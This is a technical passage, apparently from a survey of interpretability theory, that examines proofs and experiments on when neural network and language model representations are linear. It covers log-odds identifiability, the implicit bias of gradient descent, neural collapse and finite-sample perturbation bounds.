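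The condition holds if the concepts are independent, but it is doubtful for real text, where the odds of "king" against "queen" depend on the country and the century. The conclusion is also empty if a concept is equally often 0 and 1, because its log-odds are then zero and the projected differences are all zero vectors. In contexts that fix the concept, one of the two tokens has probability zero, and the theorem does not apply. Giving every combination of concepts its own token is another severe restriction, since 20 concepts would need over a million tokens.

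In simulations, Jiang and colleagues found linear structure even when they generated the dependencies between concepts at random. Matching log-odds therefore cannot fully explain the structure, so they also studied whether gradient descent contributes to it.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, allow several combinations of concepts to produce the same text. They assume that the concepts c generate the context x and the next token y separately:

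P(x, y) = Σ P(c) P(x | c) P(y | c), where the sum runs over all combinations of concept values.

For a network with perfect next-token predictions and diverse unembeddings, they derived

λ(x) ≈ A [log P(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b.

The brackets contain one log-probability for each combination cᵢ, and A and b are the same for every context. With a single binary concept, the two columns of A are negatives of each other, so the embedding is a constant plus a fixed vector times the log-odds of the concept.

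Suppose the concept is whether the subject of a French sentence is female, and the next token is "elle" if so and "il" if not. The log-odds of "elle" over "il" then equal the log-odds of the concept.

| Probability that the subject is female | Log-odds |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 90% | 2.197 |
| 99% | 4.595 |

A context that makes the concept 90% likely has odds of 9 to 1, and the logarithm of 9 is 2.197. Going twice as far in the same direction doubles the log-odds, which squares the odds to 81 to 1, a probability of 98.8%. The linear quantity is the model's evidence for the concept, not the concept itself. In a tenth of the contexts that make a female subject 90% likely, the subject is male, and the log-odds are still 2.197. Across all the contexts with that 90% probability, no probe for the subject's actual sex can have a mean squared error below 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A guarantee based on this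 theorem should therefore use log-odds as s(x), or cover only contexts that leave little doubt about the concept.

The formula also gives the embedding as a function of the log-probabilities, but a probe has to recover the log-probabilities from the embedding. Suppose a one-dimensional embedding is the sum of the log-odds of two concepts. A context with log-odds of 2.197 and 0 then has the same embedding as one with 0 and 2.197, so no probe can recover either concept. Liu and colleagues' result for linear classifiers covers only pairs of contexts that differ in a single concept.

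The most doubtful assumption is that a context and its next token together almost determine every concept. Suppose instead that token A has probability 0.8 when a concept is present and 0.2 when it is absent, and that token B has the remaining probability. If a context makes the concept 90% likely, the log-odds of A against B are 1.05. At 99% they are 1.35, and they can never exceed log 4, about 1.39. The embedding has to follow these token log-odds, so it levels off while the log-odds of the concept keep growing.

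The approximate version of the theorem excludes this case with a further condition. Let ε be the uncertainty about the concepts that remains after the context and the next token. The tokens used in the proof must imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts, with differences that shrink faster than 1/|log ε|. The matrix A is built from the same differences, so for a concept with log-odds of about |log ε|, the signal, which is the product of these differences and the log-odds, also tends to zero. The error must therefore vanish faster than the signal. The exact version, in which ε is zero, avoids this problem but needs tokens as decisive as "elle" and "il".

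### Reconstruction that preserves distances

An autoencoder needs neither pairs nor labels. Its encoder compresses an input into a short vector, and its decoder reconstructs the input from that vector. Nelson and colleagues assume that the function g that turns factors into data is smooth and reversible, and that it stretches or shrinks distances between nearby points by at most a factor of 1 + δ. They also assume that the decoder satisfies a similar limit and that the reconstruction is perfect.

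If δ is zero for both, the map from true factors to encoder outputs preserves distances. On a convex region, only combinations of rotations, reflections and shifts do that. The remixing of the ball's factors is excluded because it turns points at different radii by different angles, which stretches the distances between them. For larger δ, the encoder output matches the factors, after a rotation, reflection and shift, to within

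c √(2δ + δ²) Δ,

where δ is the larger of the two limits, Δ is the diameter of the latent space, and c depends on its number of dimensions.

This bound is very loose. In three dimensions c is about 18.8, so with δ = 1% the permitted error is 2.7 times the diameter of the whole space. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of the diameter would require a δ of about 0.0014%.

Even simple pictures break such a limit. Nelson and colleagues analyse a white square on a black background. If only the square's horizontal position varies, equal movements change the picture by equal amounts, but if its size varies too, moving a large square changes more pixels than moving a small one. They calculate that 1 + δ is already 2 when the largest square is four times as wide as the smallest. The assumption is hard even to formulate for text, because no smooth function turns factors into words.

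If the factors are also independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can separate them. ICA rotates the coordinates to make them as independent as possible, so that each one approximates a single factor, up to order and sign. This is useful when each coordinate should correspond to one factor, but it doesn't change how well a linear decoder can recover the factors.

### Filling in hidden tokens

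Many networks learn by predicting hidden parts of an input from the visible parts. Cai and Shi (2026), in *An Identifiability Theory of Masked Prediction*, study how well such training recovers the distribution of whole sequences. Their theory does not deal with the network's representations, but it covers nearly optimal models, whereas the theorems above assume perfect ones.

Cai and Shi consider data of two distinct kinds, such as code and prose. Suppose half the training text is code, and a model has everything right except that it puts the share of code at 80%. This mistake raises the loss by 0.22 when all the tokens are hidden, but by only about 0.0011 when the visible tokens always identify the kind of text with 99.9% certainty. Cai and Shi proved that when larger contexts identify the kind of text with increasing certainty, the increase in loss from a wrong share falls exponentially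 with the number of visible tokens. They call this "mode blindness".

Hiding nearly all the tokens in some examples restores the signal. In an experiment with sequences of 63 tokens, 31 of them visible, gradient descent was calculated to need about 1.1 billion steps to halve the error in the share. Leaving only one token visible in 10% of the examples cut this to 776 steps. The share was the only adjustable quantity in this experiment. The theory also assumes that all of a model's predictions come from a single distribution over whole sequences, which is not guaranteed for real masked predictors.

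Mode blindness would do little harm to the kind of linear structure that Liu and colleagues describe. A wrong share adds the same constant to the log-odds of code in every context, and a linear probe for the log-odds could absorb that shift in its constant term. In the example, the constant is 1.39, so a context that should make code 90% likely would make it 97% likely.

### Tests with known factors

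In synthetic data, researchers know the true factors and can choose which assumptions hold. Zimmermann and colleagues passed 10 factors through a random neural network and trained a second network on the output by contrastive learning. Reizinger and colleagues did the same but trained the second network by classification, with 1,000 training examples, 100 classes and 5 to 20 factors. Both groups then fit a linear regression from the learned representation to the true factors and measured how much of the factors' variance it explained.

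| Training | Setting | Assumptions about the data | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 10 factors | met | 99.4% |
| Contrastive | 11 other settings | violated | 98.1 to 99.9% |
| Classification | 5 factors | met | 99.8% |
| Classification | 10 factors | met | 97.2% |
| Classification | 20 factors | met | 82.1% |
| Classification | 5 factors, tight clusters (κ = 50) | met | 65.5% |
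| Classification | 5 factors, Gaussian scatter | violated | 99.6% |
| Classification | 5 factors, Laplace scatter | violated | 85.4% |

Linear regression on the raw inputs already explained 67% of the variance in the first row, so the improvement is smaller than 99.4% suggests. Whether a run met the theorem's assumptions also predicted its success poorly. Most of the runs that violated them did well, while the runs with 20 factors or tight clusters met them and did badly, presumably because 1,000 examples and ordinary training are far from the unlimited data and perfect optimum that the theorem assumes.

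Some violations of the theorem's assumptions do matter. Contrastive learning failed when Zimmermann and colleagues concentrated the latent vectors more tightly than the related pairs, because unrelated inputs were then as similar as related ones. Recovering each factor in its own coordinate was also more sensitive to violations. When neither the latent space nor the pairs matched the theorem's assumptions, the average correlation between coordinates and factors fell as low as 44% in some settings, compared with over 98% when both matched.

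Liu and colleagues generated binary data from concepts with random dependencies and trained a network to predict hidden variables from the rest. Linear classifiers recovered the concepts more accurately as the number of observed variables grew. This fits their theory, because more observed variables leave less uncertainty about the concepts.

Image benchmarks with recorded factors are closer to real data. Reizinger and colleagues trained networks to classify the objects in such images, then tried to predict other factors from the activations with a linear model. With a ResNet-18, a standard image network, the correlation between predicted and true object size in one rendered dataset was 0.99, compared with 0.21 from raw pixels. For the vertical position of an object in photographs of a robot arm, the correlation was 0.71, compared with 0.44 from raw pixels.

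The theorem cannot explain all of these results. It requires at least 513 classes for the networks' 512-dimensional representations, but dSprites, one of the datasets, has only three, one for each shape. A shape's position in dSprites is also independent of which shape it is, so the labels carry no information about position. Yet position could be predicted from the network's representation with a correlation of 0.99. The correlation was 0.92 from raw pixels, so the network may just have kept information that was easy to read in the input.

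Nelson and colleagues tested whether ICA could separate the factors in the representations of plain autoencoders. They scored how far each coordinate encodes only one factor, on a scale from 0 to 1. ICA raised the average score over four image datasets from 0.39 to 0.65, while the best of three specialised methods scored 0.59. The comparison used the true factors to select the training settings, which is impossible when the factors are unknown.

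### Tests on trained networks

Nobody has a list of the true factors behind ordinary photographs, so Reizinger and colleagues used attributes from ImageNet-X instead. In this dataset, people have marked photographs with attributes such as "darker" or "brighter". They took two networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer called ViT-B/16, and trained linear classifiers to predict each attribute from the layer before the output. They balanced the examples so that guessing would be right half the time, and repeated the sampling 10 times.

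Most attributes were decodable significantly better than chance, even after correction for 85 comparisons. The ResNet-50 did slightly better than the transformer. Some attributes, including "darker" and "brighter", were also decodable from the raw pixels or from untrained networks, so their decodability can't be attributed to training.

The ResNet-50 cannot satisfy the theorem's conditions, because its representation has 2,048 dimensions and the 1,000 classes of ImageNet provide only 999 independent differences. The transformer's representation has 768 dimensions, so it could meet this requirement. The ResNet-50 did at least as well as the transformer, which suggests that the theorem does not explain either result.

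Liu and colleagues tested language models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families on the 27 concepts that Park and colleagues had used. For each concept, they computed the difference between the representations of paired words and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the two sides of the pairs. They scaled the differences and the classifiers' weight vectors to length 1, then took the dot product of each difference with each weight vector. Their theory predicts that the resulting matrix is close to the identity, with values near 1 where the concepts match and smaller values elsewhere. They found this pattern and report results consistent with it for Llama-3 and DeepSeek-R1.

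Almost any representation that separates the pairs would pass this test. The values on the diagonal are large because a classifier trained on two groups of points tends to align with the difference between them. The values elsewhere are small because unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal. Neither explanation requires text to be generated by latent concepts in the way the theorem assumes.

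The same problem affects any attempt to confirm these theorems on real data. Each has the form "if the factors produce the data in this way, the representation is linear". Finding a linear representation does not show that the factors produce the data as assumed, because linear representations also appeared in synthetic runs that violated the assumptions. A passed test is therefore evidence only about the tested labels in the tested network, like any other probe result.

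A test of Liu and colleagues' theorem is more informative if it checks a prediction that would fail under a different explanation. One could generate text from known concepts, so that the exact probability of each concept in each context is available. If embeddings are linear in log-odds, moving from 90% to 99% should shift them slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%, because log-odds rise by 2.40 in the first case and 2.20 in the second. If they are linear in probability, the first shift should be less than a quarter of the second. The probabilities have to come from the generating process rather than a logistic probe, because the probe's log-odds are linear in the embedding by construction.

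## Showing that training finds a linear solution

A theorem about the best possible model applies to a trained network only if training reaches that model or one with an equivalent representation. Many settings of a large network's weights can fit the training data equally well, so a proof has to analyze the training process to show which of them it reaches.

### One function, many hidden layers

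The simplest case is a linear network with one hidden layer. It turns the input x into hidden activations h = W₁x and then into the output W₂h. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, where Q is an invertible matrix, can change h without changing the output. The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not need, as long as W₂ keeps it out of the output. *Not all solutions are created equal* gives a formula for all the optimal pairs of matrices. In a task about a hierarchy of items, one optimal network has hidden vectors that form the shape of an elephant.

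This freedom weakens claims about angles more than claims about probes. A linear probe can recover the output from the hidden layer of any optimal network, because the output is a linear function of h. But a feature unrelated to the task may be decodable in one optimal network and missing from another.

Among the optimal networks, those with the smallest sum of squared weights all have the same hidden vectors, up to a rotation or reflection, so minimizing this sum fixes the angles between them. It also discards the input directions that the task doesn't need.

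Robustness to noise in the weights favours solutions with settled angles, but accuracy on new data and robustness to noisy inputs do not. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a and then by 1/a, so that the output equals the input. If independent noise of variance σ² disturbs both weights, the average squared error for an input of 1 is about σ²(a² + 1/a²), which is 2σ² when a = 1 and about 100σ² when a = 10.

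The same paper also tests a nonlinear network, with 1,024 hidden ReLU units, on images of handwritten digits. After training, the researchers reshaped the hidden activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, though the predicted probabilities may have changed. Other changes, such as adding units that don't affect the output, preserved the network's function exactly but still disrupted the similarities between hidden vectors.

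### The direction that gradient descent reaches

A training algorithm tends to reach particular solutions among those with the same loss. This tendency is called its implicit bias, and Jiang and colleagues used it to explain why the unembedding differences for a concept become parallel.

They consider one context that makes a concept certainly present, with embedding w₁, and one that makes it certainly absent, with embedding w₀. For a pair of tokens that differ only in the concept, such as "queen" and "king", let v be the difference between their unembeddings. The simplified loss for this pair is

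exp(−w₁·v) + exp(w₀·v).

Suppose w₁ = (2, 1) and w₀ = (−1, 1). The loss tends to zero as v grows along either (1, 0.9) or (1, −1.9), because both exponents become very negative in each case. These directions are 104 degrees apart, so a low loss does not guarantee that "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "woman" minus "man".

Gradient descent finds a linear solution if the embeddings stay fixed while the unembeddings train. By a known result about classification, v converges to the direction with the largest margin, which maximises the smaller of w₁·v and −w₀·v for a given length of v. In the example, this direction is (2, −1), where w₁·v and −w₀·v both equal 3. The direction depends only on the two embeddings, so the differences for all pairs converge to the same direction.

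In a real network, every layer helps compute the embeddings, and they change throughout training. Jiang and colleagues prove in a second theorem that when the embeddings are trained too, the difference between them also aligns with v. The theorem assumes that the embeddings and unembedding differences start out perpendicular and equal in length, which is approximately true of random vectors in many dimensions. Both theorems concern one concept, two contexts and a simplified loss.

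They also describe only the limit of infinite training. Gradient descent moves v within the plane of w₁ and w₀, so any part of v outside that plane never changes. The differences become parallel only because the part inside the plane grows without limit. This growth is slow. If the part inside the plane starts at zero and the steps are very small, its length in the example is about 6 at time 1,000 and about 11 at time 1,000,000. A guarantee for a finite training run would have to include this rate.

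Jiang and colleagues ran simulations with three to seven concepts and as many dimensions as concepts, training embeddings and unembeddings together on the ordinary cross-entropy loss. The average cosine between unembedding differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2, they compared the average embedding difference between French and Spanish versions of sentences with the unembedding directions of 27 concepts. The embedding difference aligned best with related concepts, but much less closely than in the simulations. This is evidence that embeddings and unembeddings tend to align, but it can't show that gradient descent caused the alignment.

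### Strongest distinctions first

A formula describes the whole course of training for a linear network with one hidden layer. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, trained such a network to predict the properties of items such as a canary or a rose. The training data form a table of items and properties. The singular value decomposition of this table is a sum of modes, each linking a pattern over the items to a pattern over the properties. The singular value s of a mode measures the strength of that link.

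If the weights start small and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the modes train independently. Let a be the strength of one mode in the network's input-output map. Each of the two layers contributes √a, and the gradient for one layer is proportional to the weight in the other. For very small steps this leads to

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a),

where τ sets the unit of time. The solution is an S-shaped curve, as in the simplified word2vec model. A mode takes a time of about (τ/s) log(s/ε) to grow from a tiny strength ε to within ε of s.

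For example, take a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own. The table shows when each distinction reaches half its final strength, with τ = 1 and a starting strength of 0.001.

| Pattern over the items | Singular value | Time with a hidden layer | Time without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared by all four | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
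| Animals against plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Canary against salmon | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Oak against rose | 1.00 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

The network learns broad distinctions first because they account for more of the data. Saxe and colleagues derived the same order for a larger model in which properties occasionally change along the branches of an evolutionary tree. The order also depends on depth, since a network without a hidden layer learns all the distinctions at about the same time.

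Stopping training early therefore leaves fine distinctions weak. At time 2.8, the distinction between animals and plants has 90% of its final strength, but the one between canary and salmon has only 21%. If flying is the canary's own property, the network also gives "the salmon flies" a value of about 0.37 at this point. The correct value is zero, and further training eventually brings it back there.

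Small starting weights also constrain Q to be close to a rotation. Up to that rotation, an item's hidden vector has coordinates √a times the item's value in each pattern, so the angles between items' vectors are nearly the same in every run, which a guarantee about angles requires.

But a linear network cannot make a feature linear if it was not already linear in the input. In these experiments each item has its own input coordinate, so every possible label for the items is already a linear function of the input. The proof shows which distinctions the hidden layer keeps and when it acquires them, but not how a network turns a nonlinear property of pixels or text into a direction.

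### When classes become equidistant

Training can also remove semantic structure. In 2020, Vardan Papyan and colleagues discovered a pattern called neural collapse in the last layer of image classifiers trained until they fit their data. All the training images of one class end up with nearly the same activation vector. The class means become equally long and equally far apart, and each aligns with the output weights for its class. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means, measured from their common centre, is −1/9, so "cat" is no closer to "dog" than to "truck".

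Class-level features are still linearly decodable in this case. The class means are the corners of a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and a linear function can take any chosen values at those corners. A linear probe can therefore separate animals from vehicles perfectly. It can separate an arbitrary group of classes from the rest just as easily, so its success is not evidence that the network has organised the classes by meaning. The training images' activations retain no information about features that vary within a class, such as the position of a cat.

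This seems to contradict the theorem of Reizinger and colleagues, in which a perfect classifier recovers such factors. But that theorem assumes overlapping classes, so the best predictions remain uncertain and vary with the factors. In the usual setting for collapse, each training image has one certain label.

The early proofs treated every image's final activation vector as a free variable, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) justified it for deep networks with residual connections, in which each block adds its output to its input. The proof assumes equally common classes and a penalty on squared weights.

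Adding depth reduces the sum of squared weights needed to move vectors. A network with L blocks can multiply a number by eᵃ by having each block multiply it by about 1 + a/L. The squared weights then sum to L(a/L)² = a²/L, which tends to zero as L grows. A very deep network can therefore put the final vectors almost anywhere while keeping this sum small, so its optimum approaches that of the model with free vectors. The distance from perfect collapse falls roughly as 1/√L, so going from 25 to 100 blocks roughly halves it.

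This version covers blocks with one weight matrix in the part that processes each token separately. Standard transformers have two, so each block multiplies by 1 + x², where x is the weight in both matrices. The weight x then has to be about √(a/L), so the total penalty no longer shrinks with depth. Súkeník and colleagues prove collapse in this case only if the penalty in all but the last layer weakens as depth grows, and they give a dataset for which collapse fails without this condition.

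Their theorems concern optimal weights, which training may not find. They also trained networks of 2 to 34 blocks on two image datasets and a set of film reviews, with five runs per setting. Collapse was more complete in deeper networks, although they excluded runs that had not converged. Earlier work proved that gradient descent produces collapse, but mostly with free vectors. For complete networks, Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that the vectors within each class collapse in wide networks trained with a weight penalty, if at least the last two layers are linear.

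### How possible continuations shape the geometry

In language, many tokens can follow the same context, so collapse to equidistant classes is not expected. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out what replaces it. They gave every distinct context a free embedding, added a weight penalty, and studied the optimum as the penalty shrinks to zero.

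The logits then split into two parts. A finite part encodes how often each possible token follows each context. The other part depends only on which tokens ever follow the context, and it grows without limit, so it eventually determines the directions of the embeddings. To predict those directions approximately, Zhao and colleagues give each context a column with 1 for every token that can follow it and 0 for the others, then subtract the column's mean.

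Suppose the vocabulary is "dog", "cat", "oak" and "rose". One context is followed by "dog" 90% of the time and "cat" 10%, and another is followed by each half the time. Both contexts have the same column, (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5), so their embeddings approach the same direction. The embedding of a context followed by "oak" or "rose" approaches the opposite direction, and that of a context followed by "cat" or "oak" approaches a direction at right angles to these. If each context had only one possible continuation, every cosine between different columns would be −1/3, which is again neural collapse.

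The first two contexts share a direction, but their predictions differ. The log-odds of "dog" against "cat" are 2.2 in one and zero in the other. These log-odds remain linear functions of the embedding but account for a shrinking share of its length, so a probe could recover the difference exactly even though a comparison of cosines would not reveal it.

Zhao and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on about 400 distinct contexts from simple children's stories, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the minimum. The cosines between its embeddings closely resembled the predicted ones. But the theorem requires at least as many dimensions as tokens. This network met that requirement, with 128 dimensions for 104 tokens, while GPT-2 is far from meeting it. The theorem also describes a limit of optimal solutions, which Zhao and colleagues use only as a heuristic substitute for gradient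 descent.

Rare contexts are another obstacle. Most long passages occur only once in the training text, so each has only one observed continuation. A model that fitted this data perfectly would group passages by the token that happened to come next, rather than by all the tokens that could have. Large language models do not fit their data this closely, so a theorem about them has to cover training before it reaches a perfect fit.

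*On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2025) connects this geometry to the order of learning. With free vectors and a squared loss, the problem becomes the linear network of Saxe and colleagues, which learns the modes of the table of possible continuations starting with the strongest. Zhao and Thrampoulidis observed the same order with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, but could not prove it. In a small two-layer transformer, categories such as animals and plants emerged by the 20th pass through the data, and finer ones between the 40th and the 200th.

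The individual modes often had no clear meaning. Zhao and Thrampoulidis found recognisable categories, such as past-tense verbs, by combining the signs of five to seven modes. Whether such a category counts as linear depends on the loss used to define linearity. If five signs are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, a linear classifier can perfectly detect when all five are positive. But the best linear fit to that label under squared error explains only 5/31 (about 16%) of its variance.

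### Equally useful features of unequal strength

A network can learn two features equally well even though one explains much more of the variance in its activations. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a four-layer network on lists of 32 binary inputs to report the value of one input, which is easy, and whether the sum of four others was odd, which is hard. The trained network did both perfectly on new examples. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report that in this experiment the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the layer before the output, and the hard one about 5%.

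Both features are linearly decodable, because the output layer computes them with a linear function. The imbalance therefore doesn't violate a guarantee that allows any matrix W. The imbalance does matter if the activations are noisy. A feature with a tenth of the variance needs a probe vector about 3.2 times as long, which makes the variance of the noise in the probe's output ten times as large. The imbalance also affects methods that look for the directions of greatest variance. In one of these networks, the top two directions were enough to decode the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

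Lampinen and colleagues checked that the network used both features. Adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations could flip the network's answer for that feature on every test example without changing its answers for the other feature.

Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Training on the hard feature first reduced the imbalance but did not eliminate it. The rest seems to arise because a nonlinear feature can be computed in many ways, which spreads it over several patterns of activity. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its four inputs, the imbalance disappeared. Frequency also had an effect, since features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half.

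A linear probe could also read the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy from the same layer of an untrained network, so decoding it from the trained network is not evidence of learning.

In one set of experiments, image networks with residual connections learned colour before shape but represented shape more strongly. The deep linear theory predicts which associations in the data a network learns early, but it can't explain why these networks represented the later-learned feature more strongly.

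### The distance to a language model

The table lists what each proof covers.

| Result | Network | Training |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues, parallel differences | Free vectors for tokens, two contexts | Gradient descent on a simplified exponential loss |
| Saxe and colleagues, order of learning | Linear, one hidden layer | Gradient descent with tiny steps, small starting weights, squared error |
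| Zhao and Thrampoulidis, order of learning | Free vectors for tokens and contexts | Gradient descent on squared error |
| Zhao and colleagues, effect of continuations | Free vectors, at least as many dimensions as tokens | None; optimum for cross-entropy as the weight penalty vanishes |
| Súkeník and colleagues, collapse | Deep residual networks and transformers | None; optimum with a weight penalty |

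None of these results covers the training of a transformer. The proofs that analyze gradient descent use free vectors or linear layers, and the one that includes attention starts from the optimum and excludes contexts with several continuations. Súkeník and colleagues show that, for any continuous loss, the optimum of a deep enough transformer approaches that of free vectors. This could extend results about optimal free vectors to language, but not results about how training reaches them.

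Language models also usually train with Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Jiang and colleagues found similar linear structure with Adam in their simulations. But the choice of optimiser affected the result when Lampinen and colleagues used dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. Networks trained with plain stochastic gradient descent still represented the easy feature more strongly at the end of training, while those trained with Adam and a moderate rate of dropout represented the hard one slightly more strongly. A theorem about which features a network represents strongly therefore has to specify the optimiser and its settings.

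## Allowing for finite data

Most of the results so far treat the training distribution as known. A real network is trained on only a sample of it, and the theorem outlined at the start allows for an unlucky sample by including a failure probability δ. Bounding δ first requires specifying what is random.

### What the probability is over

The most familiar source of randomness is the sampling of the training data. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of training images. The bound covers every network with the lowest possible loss on those images, so it doesn't depend on the starting weights. In Karkada and colleagues' result on word2vec, by contrast, only the starting weights are random. Stochastic gradient descent adds a third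 source of randomness, the order in which it processes the examples.

In other work, the randomness comes from an assumed model of the data. Arora and colleagues' lemma, for instance, assumes a language whose hidden word vectors are drawn at random. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, write each representation as a sum of a few feature vectors plus a noise vector, and assume that the noise is small with high probability. They acknowledge that this amounts to assuming the linear representation hypothesis. Because the high-probability statement is an assumption, it can't support a claim that networks are linear.

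These guarantees cannot replace one another. Suppose a dataset happens to contain misleading sentences about queens, and every network that fits it represents sex badly. Training from 100 random starts then produces 100 networks with the same fault. A guarantee over samples allows for such a dataset as one of its rare failures. But if that guarantee covers only networks with the lowest loss, and half of all starting weights leave training stuck at a high loss, it does not apply to those runs. If 1% of randomly drawn languages lack linear structure, neither retraining nor more text can change whether English is one of them.

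Bounds on the failure probability from separate sources of randomness can sometimes be added. Suppose at most 1% of datasets are bad, and on every good dataset the starting weights and the order of examples each cause failure at most 1% of the time. A run then fails with probability at most 3%. A single overall failure rate is less informative, because a rate of 1% could mean that every dataset fails in 1% of runs or that 1% of datasets fail in every run. The difference matters to a company that trains many models on one dataset.

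### From sample statistics to directions

Proofs for finite data usually have two steps. The first step, called concentration, shows that statistics computed from the sample are close to the true ones. The average of n independent examples typically differs from the true average by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The second step, a perturbation bound, shows that a small error in the statistics causes only a small error in the representation.

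For representations built from eigenvectors, the standard perturbation bound comes from Chandler Davis and William Kahan. Let M be the true matrix, which is symmetric, and let M + E be the matrix computed from the sample. The size of the noise, ‖E‖, is the most that E can stretch a vector of length 1. The spectral gap is the distance between the eigenvalue of interest and the nearest other eigenvalue. If θ is the angle between the true eigenvector and the estimated one, then, up to a factor of at most 2,

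sin θ ≤ ‖E‖ / gap.

For example, take a 2 × 2 matrix with 10 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Noise that replaces both zeros with 0.5 has size 0.5 and turns the first eigenvector by 3.2 degrees. If the diagonal entries are 10 and 9, the same noise turns it by 22.5 degrees.

When two eigenvalues are equal, even the slightest noise can rotate their eigenvectors to any angle within the plane they span. The plane stays close to the true one as long as the other eigenvalues are far away. A linear probe can use any direction in the plane, so linear decodability depends only on the gap between the eigenvalues that the embedding keeps and those it drops. A claim about a single eigenvector requires a gap on both sides of its eigenvalue.

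### Ten thousand words and a billion pairs

A vocabulary of 10,000 equally frequent words has 100 million possible ordered pairs, so in a text with a billion neighbouring pairs, each occurs about 10 times. A count that averages 10 typically varies by √10 ≈ 3.2, or 32%, which gives its logarithm an error of about 0.32.

Suppose that an attribute t, which is +1 for half the words and −1 for the rest, adds 0.203tt′ to the PMI of each pair, as royalty did in the earlier four-word example. The vector of the words' t values is then an eigenvector, and its eigenvalue is 0.203 times the number of words, or 2,030. For N words with independent errors of standard deviation σ, Korchinski and colleagues give the noise size as about 2σ√N, which is 63 here. If the other eigenvalues are near zero, sin θ is about 63/2,030, or 0.03, so the direction is wrong by a few degrees at most.

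A second attribute with a strength of 0.200 would have an eigenvalue of 2,000. The gap of 30 is smaller than the noise, so the two estimated directions could be mixtures of the two attributes. The plane containing them would still be accurate, and a linear probe could read both attributes.

An attribute that applies to only 100 words, such as whether a wine is sweet or dry, has an eigenvalue of about 20. The Davis-Kahan bound then exceeds 1 and is uninformative. A sharper result from random matrix theory shows that an eigenvector emerges from this kind of noise only when its eigenvalue exceeds σ√N, or about 32. The leading eigenvectors of the sample matrix therefore contain almost no trace of the attribute. To exceed the threshold, an attribute of this strength would have to apply to at least about 156 words.

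The text still contains the information. Someone who knew which 100 words to examine could use the 100 × 100 block for those words, where the noise is only about 6. Without that knowledge, reducing the noise to a tenth of the attribute's eigenvalue would take about a trillion pairs.

Noise also limits how many dimensions are useful. Korchinski and colleagues calculate that eigenvectors made of noise start to spoil analogies when the number of dimensions reaches the order of √N/σ, which is about 300 in this example. Their argument that analogies survive noise in a large vocabulary assumes that σ stays fixed as the vocabulary grows. With 10 times as many words there are 100 times as many possible word pairs, so the text must grow to 100 billion pairs to keep σ at 0.32.

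These numbers rely on several approximations. The error in a logarithm is only roughly equal to the relative error in the count, and about 4,500 of the 100 million pairs would never occur, giving a logarithm of minus infinity. Korchinski and colleagues avoid this in their Wikipedia data by adding 0.01 to each co-occurrence ratio before taking the logarithm. The calculation also treats the observed pairs as independent, although a passage on one subject tends to repeat the same words.

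The least realistic assumption is that all words are equally frequent. In real text, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. By chance alone, two words near rank 10 would occur together about 100,000 times in a billion pairs, and two words near rank 5,000 only 0.4 times on average. The logarithm of the first count has an error of about 0.003, while the second count is zero about two-thirds of the time. No single σ describes the noise in both counts, so the formula for the noise no longer applies.

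### Theorems that give a sample size

The theorem of HaoChen and colleagues applies the same ideas to a neural network. They study contrastive learning on altered versions of images, such as crops. Their analysis uses a graph whose points are all possible altered images. The weight of the link between two points is the probability that a randomly chosen image produces both. The network f minimises

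−2 E[f(x)·f(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)·f(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ comes from the same image as x, and x⁻ comes from an independently drawn one. Up to a constant, this loss is the squared distance between the graph's normalised matrix of link weights and the table of the representations' inner products, suitably weighted. The best representation therefore consists of the matrix's leading eigenvectors, up to a linear map and a positive scaling of each input.

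Labels connect the representation to meaning. Suppose a classifier can identify an image's class from an altered version with an error rate of at most α, where α is small. Strongly linked points then almost always have the same label. A function that barely changes between linked points, as the label does here, is close to a combination of the leading eigenvectors and therefore to a linear function of the representation. In the simplest case, with two classes and equally common points, the best linear fit to the label has a mean squared error of at most α/λ, where λ is 1 minus the first eigenvalue left out of the representation. With α = 0.001 and λ = 0.1, the bound is 0.01, compared with a variance of 0.25 for a label that is 0 or 1 equally often.

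For λ to be large, the graph must have at most m clusters, each well connected internally. Let ρ measure that connectedness and R the complexity of the class of networks. The number of unlabelled images that keeps the extra probe error below ε is then of order

m⁶R / (ε²ρ⁴).

The term m⁶ is a million for 10 clusters and 10¹⁸ for 1,000, so the formula is more useful as a rate than as a practical sample size. The theorem also assumes that some network in the class achieves the best possible loss on the whole distribution, and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the sample.

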